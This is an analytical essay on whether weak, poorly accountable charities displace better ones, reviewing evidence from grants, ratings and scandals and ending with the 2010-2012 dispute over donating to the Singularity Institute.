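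The guide's most dramatic example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was earning money to give it away, and prosecutors charged him with fraud that December. 80,000 Hours, which was close to the events, says that in its judgement this was a huge setback for the reputation of every area he had claimed to help, but it doesn't estimate the damage.

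Charity scandals should provide better evidence, because they have clear dates. In February 2018, news broke that Oxfam staff had used prostitutes during a relief mission in Haiti. Supporters cancelled 1,270 direct debits between Saturday and Monday, according to UK Fundraising's *Direct debits cancelled as Oxfam Haiti scandal gathers pace* (2018). Oxfam normally lost about 600 a month, so this was roughly 20 times the usual daily rate. On the Tuesday it also received 78 single gifts, more than usual. These figures cover only Oxfam, so they do not show whether the supporters who left gave the money to another relief charity, kept it, or lost faith in foreign aid.

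After a scandal at one charity, some donors may move to similar charities, while others may trust those charities less. Suppose supporters withdraw 2 million pounds from the disgraced charity and give half of it to similar charities, which have a combined income of 50 million pounds. If the loss of trust also costs those charities 3 per cent of their income, they gain 1 million pounds and lose 1.5 million. If it costs them only 1 per cent, their income rises by half a million, even though their reputation has suffered. A rise in donations to similar charities therefore does not rule out damage to the cause.

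Surveys suggest that some distrust spreads beyond the charity at fault. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor Anger at Sexual Harassment Hurts Charities Even Where Abuse Didn't Happen*, some donors said they would avoid not only charities where harassment had occurred but also the causes those charities served. But 38 per cent of American respondents said they would consider giving as much as before if the charity had dealt with the problem properly. In psychological experiments, people who felt betrayed by one organisation were less willing to trust another from the same group. None of these findings measures how much money donors move as a result.

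Public trust in British charities also fell after the collapse of the children's charity Kids Company and scandals over aggressive fundraising and sexual abuse at aid charities. The Week's *Donations fall as scandal-hit charities lose public trust* reports that fewer than half of people considered charities trustworthy, for the first time, and that 21 per cent called them untrustworthy. A general decline over several years cannot show how much damage each scandal did, or whether other charities working on the same cause were hurt more than the rest.

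Reputational harm is also in some tension with the growth premise, because a scandal requires people to find out that something went wrong, whereas a weakly accountable organisation grows because they don't. The two are easier to reconcile when different people judge the organisation. Casual donors might keep giving to a research group whose papers look impressive, while specialists read the same papers and decide that the subject is not serious. The group would then grow while the cause lost recruits. A long-hidden failure could also do more damage when it became public, because the organisation would be larger and better known by then.

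### What a first organisation can do for its successors

The first group to work on a cause has to explain to journalists, donors and possible recruits why the problem matters, so later groups can spend less time doing so. Even a group with a poor programme may explain the problem well, since explaining a problem takes different skills from solving it. Donors later disagreed about whether the Singularity Institute had drawn attention to AI risk or discredited it.

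The attention is less useful if the first group's message is wrong. 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary) partly because it easily attracted publicity. It has since said several times that most people should not do this, but many still think it is the organisation's main recommendation. People who pay little attention to a cause may keep their first impression of it for years, and journalists repeat what earlier journalists wrote. A better group might have to spend its first years correcting that impression.

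Organisations also train people who later leave. In the late 1960s, several French doctors worked for the Red Cross during Nigeria's civil war and came to object to its policy of staying publicly silent about what they saw. In 1971, some of them helped to found Médecins Sans Frontières. The Red Cross did useful work, but the case shows how staff can learn about a problem from one employer and start another organisation because they disagree with its methods. However, Médecins Sans Frontières is a famous success, and nobody keeps a similar record of people who became disillusioned with a bad charity and left the cause altogether.

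The study of scientists' deaths gives some reason for caution about this benefit. The dead scientists' co-authors were best prepared to continue the work, yet their output fell, and outsiders renewed the subfield. People close to a leader may depend on the leader's money and contacts, or share the leader's assumptions. A weak charity may similarly train its staff in methods that don't work, which would make them poor founders if they left.

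Later founders can also learn from failure. If one group spends three years discovering that farmers will not use a new kind of stove, the next can try something else. 80,000 Hours has listed mistakes from its early years, such as hiring too quickly and putting effort into marketing before its service met a clear need. But a group that never checks its results may not know that it has failed, and its successors will learn much less from it than from an equally unsuccessful group that published an honest account. Weak accountability therefore reduces one of the main benefits an ineffective organisation could have.

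### Founding rates in young and mature causes

Whether an existing organisation encourages or deters others may depend on how many there already are. Research in organisational ecology, the branch of sociology that studies how populations of organisations grow and decline, has found that each new organisation tends to make further foundings more frequent when its type is rare and less frequent once there are many. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman found this pattern among American labour unions, and later researchers found it in several industries.

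The usual explanation combines legitimacy and competition. The first labour union had to persuade workers, employers and courts that unions were reasonable. The twentieth could rely on people already understanding this, but had to compete for members and organisers. As the number of organisations grows, extra recognition matters less and competition intensifies.

In a common form of the model, the founding rate is proportional to exp(aN − bN²), where N is the number of existing organisations and a and b are positive. The aN term represents legitimacy, and the bN² term represents competition. Foundings are most frequent when N equals a/(2b). The table uses invented values, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.0025, for a cause in which one organisation a year would start if none existed.

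| Existing organisations | New organisations per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.3 |

In this example, adding one organisation to a cause with five leads to about one extra founding every eight or nine years, while adding one to a cause with 35 prevents about one founding over the same period. A weak charity could therefore encourage newcomers in a young cause and deter them in a mature one.

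That is a serious but not decisive objection to applying the crowding-out argument to a cause with only two or three organisations. The founding rate counts organisations regardless of quality, so a weak charity might encourage five others that are just as weak. The model in this form treats all existing organisations alike, whereas one charity with 90 per cent of the staff and publicity could deter others even in a young cause. Researchers have usually inferred legitimacy from the number of organisations instead of measuring what people thought. They have also mostly studied types of organisation that became common, leaving out those that an early embarrassment may have prevented from spreading.

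80,000 Hours thinks that new projects carry the greatest risks in young fields. This can be true alongside the ecological finding, because 80,000 Hours is mostly concerned with bad first impressions and early choices that are hard to reverse, while ecologists are concerned with how many groups compete for the same resources. In a young cause, a donor should probably worry less about a weak group's share of the money and more about the impression it gives the public. In a mature cause with a settled reputation, competition for staff and funding is the more likely source of harm.

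### A blocked niche or an empty one

When no good organisation is doing some useful work, an incumbent may be keeping one out, or nobody may have wanted to do the work anyway. The two look the same from outside, but a donor can learn more by asking what happened to people who tried or considered trying, and by looking at whether good organisations do the work in places where the incumbent is absent.

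| Question | Suggests a blocked niche | Suggests an empty niche |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone plan a rival group? | Named people dropped specific plans because of the incumbent | Nobody can name a person or a plan |
| Why did funders reject proposals? | They said that the incumbent already did the work | They received no proposals, or only poor ones |
| What happens where the incumbent doesn't operate? | Better groups exist in similar places | Similar places have no such groups either |
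| What happened when the incumbent shrank or left? | Newcomers arrived soon afterwards | The work stopped |
| Why can't a new group hire? | The incumbent employs most of the specialists | Few people have ever trained in the subject |
| Why can't a new group get access? | Officials say that they already have a partner | Officials have no interest in the subject |

None of these signs is conclusive. A founder whose plan was weak may prefer to blame a rival, and a funder may mention the incumbent as a polite reason for refusing. Newcomers who arrive after an incumbent closes may have come because the cause had just become fashionable.

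A niche can also go unfilled because the work pays too little. In 54 of the Ugandan villages, the government had failed to find or keep a health volunteer. The NGO offered a small income and recruited about one worker in each of these villages it entered, so the lack of volunteers did not mean that nobody there was able or willing to do the job.

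## What evidence would show crowding-out

A proper test of crowding-out has to estimate how much less money better organisations have, and how much less they achieve, as a result of a poorly accountable organisation receiving more. A blocked niche is only a reason to suspect crowding-out, because it doesn't show the size of these losses.

### The quantity to estimate

Suppose a weak malaria charity unexpectedly receives £100,000. Over the next five years the money helps it raise another £60,000, and the combined income of better malaria charities is £15,000 lower than it would have been. In the first section's formula, g (the later income per pound given) is 0.6. The better charities have lost 15p for each pound of the gift, so s·g is 0.15 and the displacement share s is 0.15/0.6, or 0.25.

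Estimating crowding-out requires financial accounts from both the weak charity and its rivals. It also requires some measure of how much good the rivals' work does, because a charity that loses £15,000 might close a useful clinic or drop a programme that never helped anyone. Staff and new groups must be counted separately because the formula covers only money.

The better charities might also gain. In Hagen's model of two charities, if one receives a large enough government grant, it asks the public for less money, and the other then raises more and delivers more services. A study designed to measure only losses would miss this.

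### Incomes that rise together

Checking whether better groups shrink while a weak one grows fails as a test of crowding-out, because a cause that becomes popular raises the income of all its organisations. Suppose news coverage of a disease would have brought two charities an extra £300,000 each, but the weak one takes £100,000 of the better one's share. Their incomes rise by £400,000 and £200,000, so the accounts show both charities growing. Reinstein's chapter *Are charities in competition?* notes that household surveys have the same problem.

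The comparison can also suggest crowding-out where there was none. If a good charity's founder resigns and its work gets worse, its donors may move to the weak group. From the accounts, it would then look as if the weak group had taken the money, although the charity's work had declined first.

Deterrence doesn't show up in accounts either. If an incumbent deters four founders out of twelve, the charity register lists eight organisations and has no trace of the other four. A researcher can only infer the loss by comparing founding rates where the incumbent grew with founding rates where it did not, much as the study of scientists' deaths compared the arrival of newcomers across subfields.

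A convincing study would look at cases where a poorly accountable organisation's income changed for reasons unrelated to the popularity of the cause or how its rivals were doing.

### Grants near a cut-off

Suppose a foundation scores applicants out of 100 and funds everyone who gets 70 or more. A researcher could test for crowding-out by listing each applicant's rivals before the decision, then comparing the rivals of applicants that narrowly succeeded (scoring 71, say) with the rivals of those that narrowly failed (scoring 69). Economists call this a regression discontinuity. Yörük used the same method to compare charities on either side of a star threshold.

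Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff shows the effect of a grant only for applicants near the cutoff, which may be neither very weak nor very good. The refused applicants may also be rivals of the successful ones. If a grant adds £100,000 to the winner's income and costs a refused applicant £20,000, the gap between them is £120,000, which overstates what the grant added.

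Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, came close to this design in a study of UK National Lottery grants. They examined 5,071 applications to a programme for projects costing £60,000 or more, all decided between 2002 and early 2006. Assessors scored each application on seven criteria, such as whether the budget was accurate and whether the project met a clear need. Regional and national committees then chose which applications to fund, approving 61 per cent. The median award was about £139,000.

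The committees took the scores seriously but did not have to follow them, so no cut-off score separated successful applications from refused ones. Andreoni and colleagues instead compared how the incomes of successful and refused charities changed over the same years. They then repeated the comparison on two sets of applications that could have gone either way. The first had scores in the range where the same meeting accepted some applications and refused others. The second consisted of accepted applications that scored below the average for all successful ones, and refused applications that scored above it. The accepted ones had probably gone to an unusually easy meeting, and the refused ones to an unusually competitive one.

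A grant raised a charity's total income by just over 20 per cent on average in the years after the decision, and the estimate from borderline applications was almost the same. The incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants had grown at similar rates before the decision, which makes it less likely that the committees had simply picked charities that were already growing. Charities with incomes above £1 million showed no detectable gain, perhaps because the grants were small compared with their budgets.

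The study also provides a rare estimate of g. Among charities with incomes between £10,000 and £100,000, each pound of grant raised total income by £1.01 over five years, so the grant neither replaced other income nor attracted any. Among those with incomes between £100,000 and £1 million, each pound raised total income by £1.64, which makes g about 0.64. The £1.64 estimate is uncertain because it fell to £1.11 among applications that the same meeting could have decided either way, with a margin of error that easily includes £1.00.

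*How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh, 2025) found a similar figure for much larger gifts, the 5 billion dollars that the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave to 567 nonprofits. Within two years, these nonprofits received additional contributions worth 64 per cent of the average gift, compared with similar nonprofits that received nothing from her. They passed on 26 per cent of their new spending as grants. If some of those grants went to better groups in the same cause, the growth of the nonprofits Scott funded helped their rivals directly.

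The lottery study also looks at survival. After allowing for differences between applicants, Andreoni and colleagues estimate that a grant made a charity about 27 per cent less likely, at any given time, to stop reporting its income, which is a rough sign of closure. Survival helps the cause if the charity is good, but the finding suggests that a grant could also keep a poor one going.

All these results describe only the recipients. The lottery study did not follow other charities doing the same work, so the extra 64p might have come from people who would not otherwise have given, or it might have been money that would have gone to a better charity nearby. A further study could use the charity register to find each applicant's rivals and compare the rivals' incomes before and after the decision.

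*How do big gifts affect rival charities and their donors?* (Mayo, 2021) found that donations and charitable activity rose at charities "close" to the recipient of a big gift, but that organisations counted as substitutes for the recipient were negatively affected. An average over a whole sector could therefore show no effect even if the substitutes had lost money. A researcher who decided which charities were substitutes after seeing their accounts could get almost any result.

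### Closures and scandals

If a weak charity holds back better ones, the better ones should gain when it suddenly shrinks. Scandals can cause large drops in donations. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Wounded Warrior, Komen Show Similar Deep Donation Drops* (2018) reports that the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen raised nearly 350 million dollars in 2011, before its scandal, and 198 million in 2015. *Impact of Sanctioning* (Mayo, 2024) examined Charity Navigator's advisory notices about charities and found that donations fell by 30 per cent when media coverage increased.

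*Competition and Nonprofit's Strategic Responses* (Gayle and Harrison, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu, which found that damage to one nonprofit's reputation increased donations to others with similar missions. The study found little evidence that those nonprofits gained by fundraising harder. This is some of the most direct support for the rivalry premise.

A scandal at one charity may move donors to its rivals, but it may also reduce trust in the whole cause, which hides part of the rivals' gain. One way to separate the two effects is to compare the rivals with charities that share the cause but not the donors, for example because they work in another country. If income after the scandal fell by 3 per cent at those charities and rose by 2 per cent at the rivals, the movement of donors would have added about 5 percentage points to the rivals' income growth, assuming the loss of trust affected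 both groups equally.

Even a clean estimate of this kind would probably overstate displacement. Suppose a weak charity recruits 1,000 people who had never given to anything, then collapses, and 400 of them start giving to a better rival. Without the weak charity, none of those 400 would have been donors, but the estimate would include them as donors it had kept from the rival.

Some scandals do not reduce a charity's income. Mermaids, a British charity that supports trans young people, reported "significant spikes" in giving after a regulator began looking into serious allegations in November 2022, according to Civil Society's *What does inverse giving mean for the charity sector?* Closures have a different weakness as evidence, because a charity may close when donors lose interest in the cause, which also hurts its rivals. A closure after a fire or a founder's sudden death would be more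 informative, but such cases are rare.

### Ratings that move money

Ratings can help a charity grow for reasons unrelated to what it achieves, which is close to the situation the argument describes. GuideStar, an American information service, awards nonprofits seals for transparency without verifying their performance. *Do Nonprofit Ratings Help Donors Make Better Decisions?* (Haque, 2026) finds that nonprofits with a platinum seal receive 34 per cent more in donations than unrated ones, and that donors do not penalise poor performers that hold a rating. This supports the growth premise, although a charity that makes the effort to earn the top seal may also be better at raising money.

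A change in a rating formula provides a cleaner test. In June 2016 Charity Navigator began averaging several financial measures over three years and added a measure of debt, so a charity's star rating could change even if its behaviour had not. Mayo used such changes to estimate that moving from three stars to four raised contributions by 6 per cent, or by 11 per cent at smaller charities. Both figures are well below Yörük's estimate for small charities. She warns that the extra gifts might otherwise have gone elsewhere, but does not trace where they would have gone.

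Two studies of rivals' ratings reached opposite results. Pela (2024), in *The effect of peer ratings on nonprofit contributions*, used the thresholds between star ratings and found that a charity received less when its competitors had higher ratings. Grant and Potoski (2013), in *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Charities*, found that donations to rated charities rise and fall with their peers' ratings. The published version, Grant and Potoski (2015), extends the analysis to 3,413 charities. Highly rated peers may make donors trust a whole group of charities but also draw some donors away, and the balance could differ between periods. Pela's result may share a weakness with Yörük's, because a charity that pushed its score over a threshold might have taken donations from its rivals by fundraising harder that year.

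A star also moves too little money to show much about its effect on rivals. If it brings a charity with an income of 1 million dollars another 60,000 dollars, and 30 per cent of that would otherwise have gone to ten rivals of the same size, each rival loses an average of 1,800 dollars, or 0.18 per cent of its income.

### Randomised appeals

For household donations, the most convincing way to avoid these problems is to randomise who sees an appeal, as researchers did in the German experiment with Save the Children's videos. A difference in donations between people who saw the appeal and people who didn't then can't be explained by the popularity of the cause or the state of rival charities. To test for crowding-out, researchers would compare how much the two groups gave to other charities working on the same cause.

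Crowding-out is hard to show because researchers cannot easily see where else people give. According to Reinstein's chapter, no source records a person's lifetime giving to each charity by every method of payment. An experiment would require rival charities to share their donor records, and it would have to be larger than the Dutch mailing study, which could not rule out zero displacement.

We also learn little from an experiment with appeals to households about the effects of an organisation that grows for ten years, hires specialists and discourages new founders. Such an experiment is hardly possible in a cause that depends on six foundations, because there are so few donors to appeal to. A funder with too many good applications could draw lots among those of similar merit, then track what happens to the rivals of the winners and losers. This would deal with the lottery study's missing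 cut-off, although the funder would need many draws to learn much from the results.

When economists can't run an experiment, they sometimes use a model. Gayle and Harrison estimated how American donors choose among local nonprofits in seven sectors. When a nonprofit raises more by spending more on fundraising, 13 to 16 per cent of the extra money comes from rivals in its own sector and 5 to 13 per cent from nonprofits in other sectors. In most sectors, 73 to 81 per cent is new giving. When Gayle and Harrison simulated removing one education nonprofit from each local market, the remaining ones increased their fundraising by about 13 per cent.

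These figures are more relevant than most because they separate rivals in the same sector from everyone else. However, a sector such as education contains many causes. The type of model behind the figures also assumes that money moves between rivals in a sector in proportion to their existing shares, so it cannot detect a weak group that draws most of its growth from one small, better competitor.

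### The data a study would need

Charity registers were not designed for this question, and the most useful records are often private.

| Data | Why the study needs it | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Income by cause | A register may list malaria and cancer charities together under "health" | Registers, after someone sorts the charities by hand |
| Staff moves | Rivals may lose people without losing money | Employers and public career profiles |
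| Rejected applications | They show which groups wanted to grow and could not | Foundations |
| Abandoned start-ups | They are the only direct trace of deterrence | Incubators, funders and the would-be founders |
| Quality, measured in advance | It identifies the better groups before anyone knows who succeeded | Assessors and independent specialists |

In *"B" is for "Big Gifts"*, Duquette, Kanter and Karol (2026) used a schedule from American tax returns to produce what they call the first comprehensive map of which major donors support which charities over time. A researcher could use such a map to see whether a foundation that started funding a weak group also stopped funding a better one.

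Quality needs to be measured before the outcome is known, because success changes how people judge an organisation. If a weak group prospers and its rival closes, observers may decide that the rival was badly run, or remember it as better than it was. The lottery assessors' scores avoid this problem because they date from before each grant decision. They include a score for whether a project had clear outcomes that someone would monitor, which is a fair measure of accountability. A researcher could check whether grants to charities that scored low on this criterion harmed rivals more than other grants did.

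The scores are still a poor measure of results. The checklist for an organisation's management and finances set 10 per cent as the upper limit for acceptable administration costs, and covered whether committee members attended meetings regularly.

### Why a few dozen organisations are too few

Small numbers would remain a problem even with better data. Suppose a cause has 40 good organisations with annual incomes of £500,000 each. Half work in the north, where a weak group's annual income suddenly rises by £500,000, and half work in the south, where the group is absent. If 30 per cent of that rise comes from the northern organisations, they lose £150,000 out of a combined £10 million, or 1.5 per cent.

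Charity incomes fluctuate far more than that. Suppose the standard deviation of the changes is 30 per cent. The difference between the average changes in the north and the south then has a standard error of 30 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 9.5 percentage points. Even if the study's estimate were exactly right, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a loss of about 20 per cent to a gain of about 17 per cent.

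The table shows how many organisations, split equally between the two regions, the study would need to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss at the usual level of significance.

| True loss of income in the north | Organisations needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | about 12,500 |
| 5% | about 1,130 |
| 10% | about 280 |
| 27% | about 40 |

These numbers are probably optimistic. The precision of the lottery study's estimates suggests that its charities' incomes varied about twice as much as in this example, which would require four times as many organisations. With the study's 4,584 applications, Andreoni and colleagues could estimate the average effect of a grant to within about 5 percentage points. But for one group of 59 applications from very small charities, the estimated range was from a 70 per cent fall in income to an 83 per cent rise.

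If the whole £150,000 loss fell on one organisation instead of all 20, it would take 30 per cent of that organisation's income. People would notice, but if incomes typically swing by 30 per cent from year to year, roughly one organisation in six loses at least that much in a given year by chance.

A cause may have only one poorly accountable organisation and no unaffected region for comparison. When something happens to that organisation, all its rivals are exposed to it at the same time, so its effect on them is hard to separate from the effects of whatever else happened that year. The study in effect has a single observation, however many rivals there are. Researchers can pool similar events from many causes, but this estimates the average effect across causes, which may be very different from the effect in the cause a donor has in mind.

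### What testimony and files are worth

A small cause is easier to study in one way, because a researcher could interview nearly everyone in it. Founders' accounts, funders' files and staff surveys cannot give a precise displacement share, but they can show whether displacement happened at all and sometimes put a limit on its size.

A would-be founder's claim that an incumbent deterred them is stronger evidence the more likely they are to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an incumbent deterred a good rival. If the founder is twice as likely to make the claim when it is true, hearing it raises the chance to 46 per cent. An old email in which the founder drops a detailed plan because of the incumbent is harder to explain in any other way. If such an email is ten times as likely when the incumbent did deter the founder, it raises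 the chance from 30 to 81 per cent. Testimony from the founder's friends adds little, because they probably heard the story from the founder.

Funders' stated reasons for refusal are more useful when a researcher counts all the refusals. Suppose a foundation turned down 60 proposals over five years and mentioned the incumbent in 12 of the refusals, but its assessors had thought only three of those 12 proposals were good enough to fund. The incumbent's presence then led that foundation to refuse at most three good projects. This count leaves out people who never applied, so the researcher would also need to ask incubators and advisers about plans that never became proposals.

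Staff surveys work best when they ask about actual job offers, because people are unreliable when asked what they would have done. If five of a weak group's last 50 recruits had turned down an offer from a better group in the same cause, one in ten of those hires was a direct loss to a better group. Researchers can then ask the better group whom it hired instead. If that person was nearly as good, the cause lost very little.

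### Findings that would count against the argument

Several findings would count against the argument in a particular cause, each by undermining one of its premises:

- Gifts to the weak group bring in no later income, as with the small charities in the lottery study, or its income falls once donors learn of poor results.
- Better groups keep their income and staff when the weak group receives a windfall, and new groups start as often as before.
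- When the weak group closes, its donors stop giving and its staff leave the field.
- The groups that lost resources score no higher on a quality measure chosen in advance.
- Better groups lose something, but less than the weak group's own work is worth.

To refute the crowding-out argument, a study has to rule out a harmful amount of displacement. Finding no significant effect on rivals is not enough, because a small study will usually find none whether or not the argument is true. If g is 0.64 and the better group does four times as much good per pound, a gift does net harm only when the displacement share is above 0.64. In that case, an estimated range of 0 to 0.4 would refute the argument, while a range of 0 to 0.9 would leave it open.

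On current evidence, the argument looks weak for ordinary charities that compete for public donations. If Gayle and Harrison's upper figure of 16 per cent is right and g is again 0.64, the rivals would have to be 16 times as good as the weak group for a gift to the weak group to do net harm. The result could be very different for a cause with few specialists and a handful of funders, but none of these studies measured displacement in such a cause. A low displacement share also would not refute the milder claim that the money would have done more good elsewhere.

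## Whether to withhold money: the dispute over the Singularity Institute

In 2010, few specialists worked on risks from advanced AI, and very few funders supported them. The Singularity Institute, a California nonprofit, was one of the handful of groups in the field. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to find out how to build "Friendly AI", a very powerful system whose goals would be compatible with what people value. Donors could not easily tell whether this work was succeeding, and some began to argue on LessWrong that people who cared about the cause should stop funding the institute.

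The sums were small. In notes from an interview with the institute, Karnofsky (2011) recorded that it spent about $500,000 a year and had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 in the year before the interview. The investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of that, more than a third.

### The 2010 argument for saving the money

Jonah Sinick, the donor who wrote as multifoliaterose, quoted Karnofsky's 2009 warning about charities that use up money and people without achieving anything. He added that donors to the Singularity Institute, and to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, might be making human extinction more likely. This was close to the strong form of the crowding-out argument, but he retreated from it in the same thread. When another commenter pressed him for an estimate, he said that the expected value of funding the two groups was near zero and that his belief was unstable.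 He then restated his view as a claim that health charities in poor countries were a better use of the money.

He had also applied the warning to both groups that donors were discussing, so the better organisation that those groups might be displacing did not yet exist.

Sinick's later post on transparency and accountability relied on a different idea when it advised donors to save in a donor-advised fund. He argued that people easily deceive themselves about their charitable work and that outsiders are harder to fool, so a charity that lets outsiders check it is less likely to go wrong. He thought donors should assume the worst about a charity that doesn't. He also asked the institute to publish a list of its mistakes, as GiveWell did.

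Yudkowsky replied that assuming the worst was not rational, and asked Sinick what odds he would bet at. He had a point, since a lack of evidence about a charity is a reason to think it might be average, not just that it might be terrible. Another commenter noted that hardly any charity except GiveWell published its mistakes, so the lack of such a list revealed little about the Singularity Institute. But the tone of Yudkowsky's reply put off at least one reader, who wrote that it had done more than anything else to persuade him to stop his monthly donation.

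### Karnofsky's case in 2012

In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky wrote that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of AI risk, although he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. When he interviewed its staff in February 2011, they told him they had no immediate plans for more funding. This left him wondering whether to treat the institute as a "hold", which existing donors should keep supporting, or a "sell", which they should drop.

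By May 2012, Karnofsky had decided against it. He had three main complaints about how it was run:

- It avoided tests that outsiders could judge. He had suggested seeking impressive endorsements or developing harmless commercial products, but its goals were still as vague as "publish more papers".
- It had achieved little for an organisation whose staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational. Much of their time went on blog posts and rationality training, and it published few papers per person.
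- It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He thought that a loss of 22 per cent of the budget showed a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and that the institute had never explained it properly.

A donor could have found the theft in public records. *SIAI*, a reader's examination of the institute's tax filings, reported the theft and some accounting errors. One year's opening balance was about $70,000 too low, apparently because someone had left out part of the previous year's expenses. Later filings were consistent, so no money was missing in that case. The filings made the institute fairly transparent about its finances, but they could not show whether its research was good.

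Karnofsky also doubted the institute's whole approach. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent if it built a powerful AI that it believed to be Friendly, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the argument for the AI's safety. He preferred AI that worked like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but does not drive the car. In his view, the institute was encouraging people to build systems that acted on their own conclusions. He expected its work to have no effect on the risk of extinction, but to raise the risk if it had any effect.

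This objection does not depend on crowding-out. If the objection is right, the weak group's own work is harmful (a is less than zero in the first section's formula), so a gift could set back the cause even if no better group lost any money.

Many supporters told Karnofsky that nobody else was doing the work. He rejected this as a reason to give, and said he would be very wary of an apparently incompetent organisation even if he agreed with its mission and saw no other group pursuing a similar one. He advised donors who wanted to keep supporting the cause to open a donor-advised fund, perhaps with "existential risk" (a risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) in its name. He thought this would probably help the institute's own mission more than a donation would, "through incentive effects alone". Having to convince sceptical donors would give the institute a reason to set clear goals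 and meet them.

He came closest to the rivalry premise when he listed what he hoped his post would achieve. One possible result was that the institute would lose some support, freeing resources for "other approaches to doing good". But he did not name a better AI group that was short of money, or argue that the institute was keeping one from starting.

### What the institute and its supporters replied

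Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and said that its complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered in writing. In his full reply, he rejected Karnofsky's main objections to the institute's approach. He argued that AI that only displayed its conclusions might not be much safer than AI that acted on them, and that people would need experts on the dangers whichever kind they built. He also said that the institute's management was improving. Three or four people now regularly checked the bank accounts, for example, and the institute had a strategic plan and a donor database. He claimed that these improvements had required more funding than the institute had received in previous years.

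A commenter disagreed, arguing that many of the changes had cost very little and that others had cost less than things the institute had already chosen to spend money on, such as renting apartments in Berkeley for visiting fellows. Muehlhauser's own account partly supports this. He had solved most problems by reading expert advice and following it, and several of the changes came directly from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. When he called the institute's official advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

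Yudkowsky then made a better argument for funding the organisation. He said he had known that he couldn't run it, and the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Donations had kept it open long enough to find Muehlhauser, and had let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become director. On this account, the reforms themselves cost little, but donors had to fund the organisation for years before someone made them.

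This may well be true, but any badly run charity could ask for money on the grounds that a good manager might arrive one day. The strength of the argument depends on how likely that is, and one commenter did not think the institute had been looking for such a person. Another, who knew several other small nonprofits, thought it was normal for a volunteer-led group to take years to become professional.

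Yudkowsky said the board reported the theft even though it knew this would hurt the institute, partly because an embezzler typically moves through many nonprofits before one of them goes public. A commenter knew of another charity that had kept a larger theft secret. Donors who punish a charity for disclosing a failure give other charities a reason to hide theirs. They would do better to penalise the charity for its weak controls and give it credit for the disclosure.

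Several supporters thought the institute was valuable mainly because it existed. One had argued in 2010 that it could be useful without producing any research, since it showed people that the problem was real and that others took it seriously. Sinick answered that it might also put people off. Most people he had met outside LessWrong who had heard of the institute, including some with science doctorates from leading universities, thought it was full of crazy people. His opponent replied that they would have called the idea crazy whoever had proposed it. Neither had evidence that could distinguish dislike of the institute from dislike of the idea.

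Muehlhauser also said that the institute should probably close and pass on its donors and best staff if someone launched a more effective group that was just as flexible. But he thought reform was easier than starting again, because the institute had already gathered much of the available money, attention and talent, so new organisations would tend to be less capable. A critic could use the same facts to support the rivalry premise. Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had also gained some bad reputation, which a new group could start without.

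### What happened afterwards

In early 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned mainly to technical research. Sinick had already written about how the dispute went wrong in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*. He observed that both sides in a strong disagreement often sincerely believe they are right, and that a belief can look absurd to someone who doesn't know the larger context. In February 2014 he added a note to his original post, saying he had explained himself badly and the post was needlessly negative. He also wrote that MIRI had changed a great deal and that his criticisms did not apply to its current form, though he did not say they had been wrong in 2010.

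Karnofsky's views changed too, and in 2016 he published an account of the changes. He wrote that he had come to see risks from advanced AI as a much more important cause than he once had. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell. It gave MIRI $500,000 that year despite doubting that the research was worth much. It was also unsure of its own judgement, and it credited the institute with drawing attention to the problem early.

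In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. By then a respected machine-learning researcher had given Open Philanthropy a very favourable review of one of MIRI's results. Open Philanthropy had also funded several other groups, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach above all others.

The number of organisations grew in the meantime. The institute spun off the Center for Applied Rationality, a training group, in 2012. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started in Cambridge the same year, followed by the Future of Life Institute in 2014, the AI company OpenAI in 2015 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016.

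Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, links the institute to two of them. According to the institute's staff, he spent several days in the San Francisco area looking for someone who could refute its ideas. He found nobody, and became a donor. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, he told Karnofsky that the institute's annual conference was valuable as a place to discuss and spread these ideas. He later co-founded the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute.

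### How the premises fared

The growth premise has mixed support. Donors did not abandon the institute over the theft. It had gross receipts of $631,794 in 2009, and a staff member expected more the next year. But these were modest sums for an organisation about ten years old, and the large increase came only after a funder had commissioned a review of the research. Its most important donors were not casual givers either. Tallinn had looked hard for reasons not to give. Thiel's reasons for giving are less clear, and Karnofsky suspected that he might support the conference, or ambitious technology in general, more than the research.

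There is little sign of rivalry between the Singularity Institute and the Oxford institute. According to one commenter, the Oxford institute got most of its money from another donor, James Martin, so the two groups hardly competed for their main funding. The Oxford institute also hired one of the Singularity Institute's research associates, which is the direction critics would have wanted staff to move. New groups then appeared while the Singularity Institute was still operating. This fits the pattern in which an early organisation makes later foundings more likely, but it does not rule out that the Singularity Institute deterred some founders. The Cambridge centre might have started in 2008 if the Singularity Institute had not existed, and neither Sinick nor Karnofsky looked for people who had abandoned plans to start a similar group.

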